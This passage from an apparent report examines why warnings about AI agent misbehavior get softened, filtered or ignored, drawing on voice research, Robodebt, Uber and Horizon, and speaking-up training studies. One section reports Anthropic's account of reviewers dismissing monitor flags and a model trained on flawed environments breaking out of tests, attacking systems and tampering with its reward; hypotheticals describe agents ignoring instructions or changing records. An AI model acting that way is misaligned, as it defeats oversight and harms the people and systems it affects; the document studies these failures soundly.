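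WRITER sells companies a way to control their AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these answers. Its published accounts of the survey also disagree on details. The press release lists the United States, the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Benelux countries, while WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) includes Australia and leaves out Ireland and Benelux. The release reports that 35 percent of executives weren't very confident they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent, while *The invisible crisis* reports that 23 percent can't stop one. These percentages may come from grouping the same answers differently, but the discrepancy is still a reason to treat "three in ten" as a rough figure.

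It also reports that 36 percent of executives said their company had no formal plan for supervising AI agents. This result may matter more to operators, because without a plan, even an employee who feels safe speaking up may not know whom to tell.

Other surveys provide only indirect evidence. BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed more than 200,000 US workers and found that employees had become less comfortable raising questions and concerns with leaders in every quarter since 2020 (cited in World Economic Forum, 2025). The decline began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI can't have started it, though it may have added to it. The Charter and Use.ai surveys are more recent and concern AI, but their reported results are about trust and admitting ignorance.

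No independent survey seems to have covered what operators did after an agent broke an instruction. Asking "The last time an agent did something you hadn't asked for, whom did you tell?" would be more useful than asking whether people feel safe, because it is about something that happened. The answer options would need to include "nobody, I just ran it again".

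## What managers do with a warning

When an operator reports an agent's misbehavior to a manager, the manager decides whether to act on the report, escalate it, tone it down or set it aside. The manager may also think less of the operator who made it, and research suggests this happens often enough for employees to worry about it.

### Challenging and supportive messages

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares challenging voice, which tries to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. An operator who says that the agent altered records without approval and should lose access to them is using challenging voice. Saying that the agent saves ten hours a week and should keep its permissions is an example of supportive voice.

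The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication* summarises the three studies behind the paper. The first used data from store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants. People who used supportive voice got better performance ratings, and those who used challenging voice were more often rated as poor performers. People who are doing badly may have more to complain about, so this doesn't prove that challenging the boss lowers a rating.

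In the second study, 45 MBA students and working professionals played a manager and read what an employee had said. Those who read challenging comments saw the employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and they were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas. The employee was fictional, so a bad work history couldn't explain the difference. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain's new music department. Team leaders also gave lower ratings to members who challenged them and were less likely to endorse those members' suggestions.

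The three studies found effects in the same direction in quite different settings, although students who play managers for an hour have no department to protect, and some challenging ideas deserve rejection. *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (Shipman, 2025) describes more recent research by Troy Smith and colleagues on which followers leaders choose to empower. They traced leaders' preference for "bootlickers" over "boat-rockers" partly to how threatening each kind of follower seemed. If employees get less authority because they raise problems, they will have less influence the next time they give a warning.

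A good relationship with the boss may not help much. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees they felt close to, although the researchers had expected them to be. Employees with strong relationships were also no more likely to bring such messages.

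### Managers who doubt themselves

Managers differ in how badly they take criticism, and confidence seems to be one reason. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) examined managerial self-efficacy, or managers' belief that they can meet the expectations of their role. In a field study, managers with low self-efficacy asked for less input than others, and their employees spoke up less.

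The researchers then ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less capable as managers. These participants asked for less input, gave a lower rating to an employee who spoke up and were less willing to carry out the employee's suggestion. Ego defensiveness, the urge to protect one's self-image, explained the effect. The experiment matters because the field study alone could not rule out the opposite explanation, that managers lose confidence when nobody tells them anything.

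AI agents could make this problem worse. A finance manager with 20 years' experience of judging invoices may have only three months' experience with the agent that now pays them. If an operator reports that the agent has ignored an instruction, the manager may not know whether this is serious, how to check it or what to do next. By saying "the vendor will have thought of that", the manager can end an awkward conversation without revealing this. But some managers may find it easier to hear about a fault in a system they don't claim to understand than in work they have done for years.

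Managers and employees can also disagree about whether the employee gave a warning. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, Detert and Romney studied how closely managers and employees agree on how much the employee speaks up, and how that agreement relates to performance ratings and dismissals. A softened warning could easily cause such a disagreement, because the operator may feel they have fulfilled their duty to report while the manager remembers only a cheerful update.

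### Bad news on its way up

Most warnings have to pass through several people before they reach someone who can, for example, withdraw an agent from a whole company. Some of the best evidence on what happens to warnings along the way comes from software projects, where managers regularly report progress to executives. Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and colleagues drew on 14 information technology studies spanning about 15 years. According to Carrier Management (2014), they found that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior management, mainly because they have less power.

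In *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, Kelly quotes an estimate that software project managers write biased reports 60 percent of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. By that estimate, more than 40 percent of reports are too optimistic, fewer than 20 percent are too pessimistic, and 40 percent are unbiased. An executive can't correct for this by assuming that every project is a little worse than reported, because many reports are accurate or too pessimistic.

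Researchers have also studied this reluctance in experiments. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested what makes people willing to report bad news about a project, both inside and outside their organisation. Among other factors, they varied how much damage would follow if the person said nothing.

Small losses at each level add up quickly. If each of four managers passes a warning on with probability 0.7, the chance that it reaches the top is

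0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Each manager passes on most of the warnings they hear, but three out of four are lost across four levels of management. With two levels, about half would get through.

A warning can also fail when every manager passes it on. Suppose an operator's report scores 100 for seriousness, each manager makes it sound 20 percent less serious, and an executive acts only on reports that score above 60. After four managers the score is 41 (100 × 0.8⁴), so the executive reads the report and does nothing. Asking the managers whether they passed the warning on would not reveal the problem, because they all did.

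Some filtering is necessary, since an executive who received every complaint would soon stop reading them. The trouble is that a filter can look excellent from above. Suppose 1,000 warnings start at the bottom, ten of which concern real dangers, and that each manager passes on 70 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the false ones:

| | Real dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10 | 990 |
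| **After one manager** | 7 | 198 |
| **After two** | 4.9 | 39.6 |
| **After four** | 2.4 | 1.6 |

About four warnings reach the executive, and most of them are about real dangers. The executive therefore has good reason to think that the managers below have sound judgment, but cannot see that they also stopped seven or eight warnings about real dangers.

Bad news may have no effect even when it reaches senior executives. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a summary of the same research in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that they often ignore it and calls overconfidence an occupational hazard at that level. A Dutch summary, Boom Management's *Projectrapportage vijf fatale instinkers*, adds that executives often take bad news less seriously when it comes from someone without a formal control role, such as risk manager or auditor. Operators rarely have such a role.

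More auditing does not necessarily solve this. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, observed a cycle of distrust in some projects. Teams felt that auditors treated them unfairly and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and examined the reports more closely, which made the teams even more defensive.

### Robodebt

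Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that claimed money back from people on welfare. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, a report by the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). The scheme used tax office records of a person's yearly income and spread that income evenly over the year, although the law based payments on what people earned each fortnight.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation treated them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and could produce a debt they did not owe.

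Officials had noticed the flaw before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists their warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director in the Department of Social Services, wrote that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a branch manager there, wrote in a draft email that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and that current law did not support it. That wording was toned down before the department gave its view.

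Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," and described this as a fraudulent act. Her warning was blunt, but the department automated more of the process later that year.

In January 2017, after critical stories in the press, the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, sent staff a message about the system. Taylor thought that someone must be misleading Campbell and wrote to her directly the next month. Her email, headed "Respectful correction", is among the exhibits in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022). In it, Taylor told Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and recovered debt. The exhibits also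 include a forwarded copy, so the email was passed on within the department. Taylor retired later in 2017, and the scheme ran for more than two years after her email.

The Goulburn Post reported testimony from union officials that their members had also repeatedly raised concerns from around 2017. In July 2017 the department's general counsel, who was much more senior than Taylor, attended a conference where a barrister argued that the averaging was unlawful, and sent Campbell a summary. Robodebt ended two months after the solicitor-general, the government's senior lawyer, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not on their own prove a debt. Other pressures, including court cases, were also building by then. The solicitor-general's advice was close in substance to what Mason had written almost five years earlier.

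The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, praised Taylor in her final report, writing that "the shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to" (quoted by Shorten in *Robodebt hero awarded King’s Birthday honour*). The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to staff feedback.

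Money was probably part of the reason so many warnings failed. The Goulburn Post also described an email suggesting that the government was pushing for the scheme because it could save about A$1.2 billion. A manager who agreed with Taylor would have had to tell ministers that these savings did not exist. Investigators later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code 97 times by failing to show care, integrity and due diligence (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*).

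Managers can fail to act on a correct warning for years without meeting the legal definition of corruption. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, reports that the NACC was satisfied that four of them, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

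### Uber's test cars

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed company executives and lawyers about the safety of the cars. The technology news site The Information published details of the email that December. "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February," Miller wrote. He added that some of the people behind the wheel did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained.

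Five days later, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car, an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017.

The NTSB's 2019 report gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, and blamed all of this on an inadequate safety culture. Managers could have checked whether operators were paying attention by reviewing recordings from cameras inside the cars, but they rarely did. Miller's concerns overlapped with the NTSB's, although the NTSB had the benefit of hindsight.

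Unlike Taylor's first messages, this warning came from a manager, went straight to people with the power to stop the tests, and contained numbers. But the recipients had only five days to act on it. That is not long for a large company to look into a broad complaint, and they could reasonably have wanted to check Miller's figures first. NTSB records show that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and that in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Someone who knew those figures might have been sceptical of the warning and concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

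Still, Uber could have made the tests safer before finishing an investigation. It suspended them in every city within a day of Herzberg's death, so a short pause had been possible all along. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits this outcome fairly well, though the operator had been inattentive.

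### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, self-employed sub-postmasters run thousands of local post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them a new accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. Faults in the software could make it look as though money was missing from a branch. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for such shortfalls, and many made them up from their own savings.

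They normally reported problems by calling a helpline. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, found an unexplained shortfall of more than £6,000 in December 2000. Over the next three years, he and his staff called the helpline 507 times, including 85 calls about Horizon and problems with balancing the accounts. Bates refused to accept liability for losses he couldn't investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, in the north of England, called 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for the money and won, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs.

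Helpline workers told many callers that nobody else was having trouble with the system. This was false, and it kept sub-postmasters from finding each other. Some workers may have believed it, since staff who handle one call at a time cannot easily see a pattern.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters to consider calls together. Suppose that, before anyone calls, there is a 2 percent chance that the software is creating false shortfalls, and that a call about an unexplained shortfall is three times as likely if it is. One call raises the chance to about 6 percent, which is low enough for a busy person to blame the caller's arithmetic. Five independent calls raise it to about 83 percent, but someone who considers each call separately will estimate 6 percent every time and never suspect the software.

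The sub-postmasters who called were also suspects. When one blamed the software for a missing £6,000, a thief might have said the same, and the Post Office had a financial interest in not believing the claim. Operators who report an agent's action after approving it could face similar but milder suspicion.

The failure went well beyond the helpline. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Around 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon data, and the report found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon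 could cause false shortfalls, 19 years after Bates's first call. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the convictions.

### Where each warning stopped

| Case | Who warned | Route | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | A compliance officer | Supervisor and help desk, then the head of the department | It reached the top after a year, and the scheme continued |
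| **Uber** | An operations manager | Email to executives and lawyers | It reached the top at once, but nothing changed in the five days before the crash |
| **Horizon** | Sub-postmasters | Helpline | Staff handled calls one by one, while others in the organisation defended the system |

Filtering between levels explains only part of this. It fits the helpline calls and the changes to Kimber's email, but Taylor and Miller both wrote directly to senior people, and that did not help in time. A company could give every operator the chief executive's email address and still fail at the last two links, being heard and producing a change.

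The people who gave warnings also had only part of the evidence. Taylor could see that individual debts were wrong, but the legal advice was elsewhere in the government. Bates knew that his own accounts did not balance, but he couldn't look inside the software as Fujitsu's engineers could. In both cases, someone with both parts would have had a very strong argument. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* that whether speaking up helps a unit depends on where the information goes.

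Like the sinking of El Faro, these cases left detailed records because they ended in disaster. The Robodebt commission alone obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The cases therefore can't show how often managers ignore warnings. Even if managers acted on 99 of every 100 serious warnings, the public record might still consist almost entirely of the ones they ignored.

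### The managers' side

Hindsight also makes the right warning easy to find. At the time, it was one message among many, and most of the others were probably mistaken, trivial or already being dealt with. A manager who dismisses every warning will usually be right, and so gets little practice in recognising the warnings that matter.

In 2017 a tribunal found that the Robodebt debts were not legally enforceable. In hostile questioning at the later hearings, counsel asked Ms Bundy, the manager of the department's appeals branch, how she could have failed to read the decision. She answered that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that even a branch of 400 people could not read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

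She was right that no manager could read 13,000 decisions, but divided among 400 people they come to about 33 each a year, or fewer than one a week. Those people had other work, and someone who reads a decision may not see what it means for a whole scheme. Still, the branch needed only a few people to pick out the decisions with wider consequences and show them to her. The royal commission later recommended roughly such a system.

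Managers can also save attention by sorting warnings by how much harm they might prevent, instead of how likely they are to be true. Suppose 2 percent of warnings are correct and checking one costs $500 in staff time. If a correct warning would prevent a $1,000 loss, checking it is worth only $20 on average, so the manager should let it go. If it would prevent a $1 million loss, checking it is worth $20,000 on average, so the manager should check it even though it is probably false.

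A manager may also know something the operator doesn't, such as that a repair is due on Friday. If the manager doesn't explain this, even a good decision looks to the operator like being ignored, and raising concerns seems more futile.

### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that people have trouble receiving even a clear warning. Fear, rank and tact can make people delay or soften warnings, but they don't affect an automated monitor. If late or softened warnings were the only problem, people should respond much better to a monitor's flags than to a colleague's warnings.

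Anthropic trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and earns a reward for success. Each task has an environment, which includes the tools the model can use and the scoring rules. If a flaw in the environment lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic therefore used automated monitors to look for these flaws, and people decided what to do about each flag.

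This arrangement was under strain by the spring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month so staff could rebuild the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put each one back only after someone had fixed it.

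Anthropic then admitted that human reviewers had, in some cases, dismissed correct flags as false positives, and that flawed environments "remain[ed] in training longer than they should". The company does not say how many cases there were or why the reviewers dismissed the flags. The reviewers may have had too many flags to examine each one properly, or seen so many false ones that they came to expect them. They may also have wanted to avoid delaying a colleague's work. Any of these reasons would be understandable, even in a reviewer who cared about safety.

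It is also uncertain how much harm came from dismissing these flags. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what they could do. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows why such flags matter, but it used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't measure the harm from the flags that were dismissed. Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

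The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make flags more accurate. It will probably need both changes. If dismissing a flag takes more effort but most flags are still false, reviewers will fall further behind, and they may start writing the required justification as automatically as they once clicked "false positive".

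Someone has to recheck dismissed flags to find out how often reviewers are wrong, because stricter criteria won't show this either. If a second reviewer examined a random 100 dismissed flags without knowing the first decision and found eight real flaws, the company could estimate that about 8 percent of its dismissals were mistakes. The same check would work on operators' reports that a manager closed without action.

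## What leaders and training can change

Most attempts to get more warnings from staff have trained the staff themselves. Fewer have tried to change how managers treat their staff, although one of the largest experiments in this field did.

### Challenge phrases from the cockpit

The best-known training of this kind is crew resource management (CRM), which teaches flight crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Airlines developed it around 1980, after crashes in which crews had failed to share or use what they knew. US regulations require airlines to train pilots and flight attendants in it. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), covers how to design, reinforce and assess the courses.

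Flight crews practise briefing each other, dividing up work in an emergency and questioning decisions, often in a simulator, and then discuss how it went. They also learn to challenge a decision in steps, starting with a question or a mild remark and becoming firmer if nothing changes. Under the two-challenge rule, a first officer who gets no adequate response to two clear challenges takes over the controls, because the captain may be ill or have lost track of the situation. Hospitals teach a milder version, in which someone who has raised a concern twice without success takes it to a more senior person.

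El Faro's officers had no obvious next step after the captain turned them down. An operator can often close the agent's session, which is much easier than taking the controls of an aircraft.

Other methods give people a form of words to use:

| Method | What the speaker does | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **CUS** | Says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue" | "I'm uncomfortable with the agent having access to payroll." |
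| **DESC** | Describes the situation, expresses the concern, suggests an alternative and states the consequences | "It changed 40 records overnight without approval. That worries me. Let's suspend its access so it can't change more tonight." |
| **Advocacy plus inquiry** | Gives an opinion and asks for the listener's | "I think it ignored the spending limit. What do you see in the log?" |

A set phrase makes it harder to soften a warning until it sounds routine, and it saves a junior person from having to find words that are firm but polite. The listener has to know the phrase too, because a manager who has never heard of CUS may take "I'm uncomfortable" as a passing personal feeling. CRICO's *Operating Room Team Training Collaborative*, guidance from an insurer of Harvard-affiliated hospitals, recommends that each work area agree on a standard way to raise concerns, and that leaders accept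 this language when people use it.

Evaluations of CRM training are fairly encouraging. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found large effects on participants' attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on their knowledge. Participants rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published accounts from aviation and other fields, reached a more cautious conclusion: researchers had yet to determine the training's true impact.

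These conclusions are compatible. Training can improve how crews communicate in a simulator, but a reduction in crashes is hard to show because crashes are rare and because aircraft and air traffic control improved during the same decades. CRM also covers much more than speaking up, so a large overall effect on behavior doesn't show that junior officers challenge captains more often. The silence that Bienefeld and Grote found among airline crews persisted despite such training.

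### A workshop for anaesthetists

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an unusually direct test of speaking-up training. The participants were 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, all on a mandatory course in crisis management. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation and the other 36 to take it afterwards.

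The workshop explained why speaking up matters, taught conversational techniques and a step-by-step guide, and included role-play, according to the trial's public record, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*. The comparison group had a session on resuscitation instead. During the simulated operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse inappropriately switched on a speakerphone, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's bloodstream. The researchers used video to compare the two groups' responses.

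They found no statistically significant difference in any of the three events. This result matters because the conditions favoured the workshop. The participants were experienced doctors rather than students, and they had only just practised the techniques. No real patient was at risk, and the surgeon who fell asleep had no influence over their careers. If they didn't speak up noticeably more during the same course, it seems unlikely that they would months later in a real operating theatre.

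The trial is good evidence against a dramatic improvement from one workshop, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Suppose that 25 percent of untrained anaesthetists would speak up in a given event. A trial of this size would detect an increase to 60 percent about 86 percent of the time, but an increase to 40 percent only about 27 percent of the time.

In discussions after the simulation, the reasons participants often gave for not speaking up were uncertainty about the problem, respect for experience and expected repercussions. They said that a step-by-step guide and a second opinion helped. Familiarity with the other person was a common hurdle but also a common help. A workshop can provide the guide, but it can't do much about the repercussions or provide a colleague to ask for a second opinion.

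### Reviews of training in health care

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) compared 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in health care, with mixed results. In an earlier simulation study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists spoke up more after learning the two-challenge rule. But the researchers had told the trainees they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores.

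Some other studies of behavior had positive results. In a randomized trial of training for newborn resuscitation, trained participants asked more questions, shared more information and were more assertive in a simulation than a control group. The course taught several teamwork skills, so its advice about speaking up may not explain all of the improvement.

*Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021), a larger review of 34 studies, found most of the results inconclusive. The vast majority of the studies measured perceptions, or behavior in a classroom or simulation, rather than behavior at work. In South Korea, medical students became more confident about raising colleagues' errors after a course, but their confidence about raising senior doctors' errors stayed low. In another study, medical interns had better knowledge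 and attitudes after training, but their behavior did not change. That result is hard to interpret because the behavioral test involved breaking bad news to patients and families, which the course apparently hadn't covered.

Reviews limited to assertiveness training are more favorable. *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students* (Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones, 2017) concluded that the training worked for nurses and medical trainees. *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and also found that training can make nurses more assertive. All 21 studies tested what the nurses had learned, but only two measured the effect on their behavior, and none measured patient outcomes.

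Choosing a measure of improvement is hard. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one study in which a hospital had fewer near misses and other serious events to investigate after training, and another in which reports of unprofessional behavior rose over three years. They treat both results as improvements. Both interpretations may be right, but a count of reports can't confirm either one unless researchers also know how many incidents the staff saw.

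The research gives some reason to expect longer, practical training to help, but little reason to expect much from a single session. Several researchers suggested that a longer programme would have worked better. In one study, people who attended more sessions improved more, although this may be because the keenest people attended more often.

### The person who hears the warning

Assertiveness training can't help much when staff have already spoken up clearly. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient at a 691-bed US hospital whose cardiologist had prescribed dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug, although the patient's heart tracing showed that it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and emphatically told the cardiologist. The cardiologist insisted on giving the drug, and the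 patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

The hospital decided that the staff had lacked a way to take their concern further, and gave them a list of people to call. In a later survey, 89 of 128 respondents said they had at some point worried that a colleague's actions could harm a patient. Forty-eight of those 89 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that colleague and their own supervisor, a problem that better phrasing wouldn't have solved. Only about 9 percent of the staff invited had responded, so these shares may not apply to the whole hospital.

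A leader who won't listen can also undo an otherwise promising programme. Jones and colleagues describe a project that introduced staff forums in 25 medical practices. It failed in seven, and in each of these a leader, usually the physician or practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. Staff stopped trying to speak up. Where physicians encouraged discussion, staff were more likely to report that speaking up had improved.

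Senior managers' visits to hospital wards have had similarly varied results. During these "walk rounds", executives ask staff about safety and are supposed to follow up on what they hear. In one programme that researchers followed for six years, the share of participants who said they reported more incidents rose from 30 to 90.5 percent. The hospital resolved 96 percent of the issues, and 73 percent of them had not come up through other methods, such as incident reports. Elsewhere, executives treated concerns with little respect or failed to keep their promises, which made staff less willing to take part in later efforts. In one British study, the visits became more like inspections.

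The earlier inequality, p × B > q × C + e, helps explain these differences. A workshop can reduce e, the effort of speaking up, by giving operators words to use. It may also raise p, the chance that a report leads to action, if clearer words are more persuasive. But both p and q, the chance of a penalty, depend largely on what the listener does. A course can raise operators' hopes by telling them their managers want to hear from them, but those hopes won't last if the managers act otherwise.

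Suppose training persuades 40 silent operators to start reporting, and after each attempt, half of those whose report led nowhere give up. After three attempts, about 7 of the 40 will still be reporting if managers act on 10 percent of reports, compared with about 20 if managers act on 60 percent. A survey on the last day of the course wouldn't show this difference, because the training is the same in both cases.

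### Managers who ask

Employees seem to speak up more to managers who are open to their ideas. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. They compared managerial openness, which includes listening to ideas and sometimes acting on them, with transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring people with a vision. Openness was more consistently related to how much employees spoke up, even after the researchers accounted for employees' personality and job satisfaction. Psychological safety appeared to explain the connection.

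Detert and Burris found that the link between a manager's openness and employees speaking up was strongest among the best performers. An open manager may therefore hear more from people who already do well and still hear little from those who are struggling. An operator who approved an agent's harmful action may be in the second group. Another limitation is that they studied suggestions for improvement rather than reports of problems.

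Asking directly may help for similar reasons, as it seemed to in the newborn units that Nembhard and Edmondson studied. Jones and colleagues describe research on infection prevention in which nurses were more likely to speak up when physicians clearly valued what they said. These studies are observational, so the link may arise partly because managers ask more questions of teams that already talk freely. An experiment that randomly assigns managers to change their behavior avoids this problem.

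### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran an experiment at the pharmaceutical company Sandoz/Novartis with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees in over 65 countries. For six weeks in autumn 2021, the company asked managers in two groups of teams to meet one-on-one with each team member every week. It sent them emails, reminders and a page of advice. Managers in the comparison group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

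Managers in the "needs" group were advised to look beyond daily work and ask what mattered to each person, such as career hopes, work-life balance or relationships in the team. Those in the "tasks" group were advised to ask what was getting in the way of each person's best work, such as competing goals or faulty technology, and help remove it.

The company measured psychological safety by asking employees whether their team valued different perspectives and whether they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results compared with the control group were:

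| | Needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **All teams** | +1.8 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| **Teams with the lowest initial safety** | +4.4 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| **Teams in the middle** | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| **Teams with the highest initial safety** | −0.7 (not significant) | −1.2 (not significant) |

The average gain of 1.8 points is small, at about 0.16 standard deviations, but it came from a few emails that managers were free to ignore. They seem to have followed the advice only in part. In calendar data from 138 teams, employees in the comparison group had about 1.4 one-to-one meetings a month before the experiment, and the needs advice added roughly a third of a meeting. That is still far short of one a week, so the effect might have been larger if managers had followed the advice fully.

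The needs advice looks better on average, but the difference could easily be chance. The larger gain among the least safe teams is promising because a company would most want to help those teams, but it is based on only 162 teams divided among three groups. The main analysis covered the 508 teams that had at least five responses in both surveys, the minimum the company required. In a later version of the paper, Castro and colleagues add that the advice worked particularly well for junior leaders and mostly male teams.

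A separate survey about the company as a whole asked the question most relevant to getting more warnings, which was whether employees felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. Neither kind of advice had a significant effect on the answers. The researchers concluded that feeling safer within a team doesn't automatically make people feel safer in the wider organisation. The estimated effect for the needs group was only 0.2 points, but the margin of error runs from about −1.6 to +2.1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a gain as large as the one within teams.

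The distinction matters when a report has to go outside the team. An operator may be comfortable telling a sympathetic manager that an agent has copied customer data, but still worry about what the security department or the agent's sponsor will do. The experiment in the 2022 paper also measured survey answers and meetings, not how often people spoke up. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, a later article by the researchers, nonetheless refers to increases in speaking-up behaviors.

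Even so, the result shows that psychological safety can change within weeks and that managers don't need a long course to begin. A one-to-one meeting also lets an operator mention something odd privately, without interrupting a group or embarrassing the boss. A manager could add one question to the meeting, such as "Has an agent done anything this week that you didn't expect?"

### Advice for teams that use AI

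*How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* (Seth and Edmondson, 2026) applies similar ideas to teams that work with AI. It describes "trust ambiguity", in which AI errors make people doubt both the AI's output and their own judgment. A colleague who makes a mistake can explain it and take responsibility, while an opaque AI system makes it harder for the team to work out what went wrong. The paper recommends that leaders treat the introduction of AI as something the whole team has to learn, encourage experiments, admit their own mistakes, show curiosity, and agree in advance on how to handle failures from sensible experiments.

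Much of this advice seems sensible for operators. A manager who says "I approved something on Tuesday without reading it" makes it easier for others to admit the same. But the advice draws on research from before AI agents, and nobody has yet shown that it leads operators to report more agent misbehavior. Leaders also need to be careful about encouraging experiments when an agent can delete files or pay invoices. Operators should know which systems they can experiment on, or they may reasonably wonder whether a harmful action counts as a welcome failure or a breach of the rules.

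There is some direct evidence about psychological safety and AI, but it concerns whether employees use AI, not whether they report its misbehavior. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees at a global consulting firm, about 56 percent of whom used AI tools in their work. Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with 30 percent higher odds of using them. Employees usually differed by less than a point, though. For a typical difference of one standard deviation, the odds ratio implies a rise in use from about 56 to 60 percent.

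Among employees who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often or how long they had used it. The survey collected all its data at one time, so it can't show that safety caused anyone to start using AI. More importantly for operators, it measured adoption but not whether anyone had reported a problem with an AI tool. If psychologically safer teams adopt more AI, they may also see more misbehavior, so a rise in their reports wouldn't necessarily mean that each person had become more willing to speak up.

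### A trial with operators

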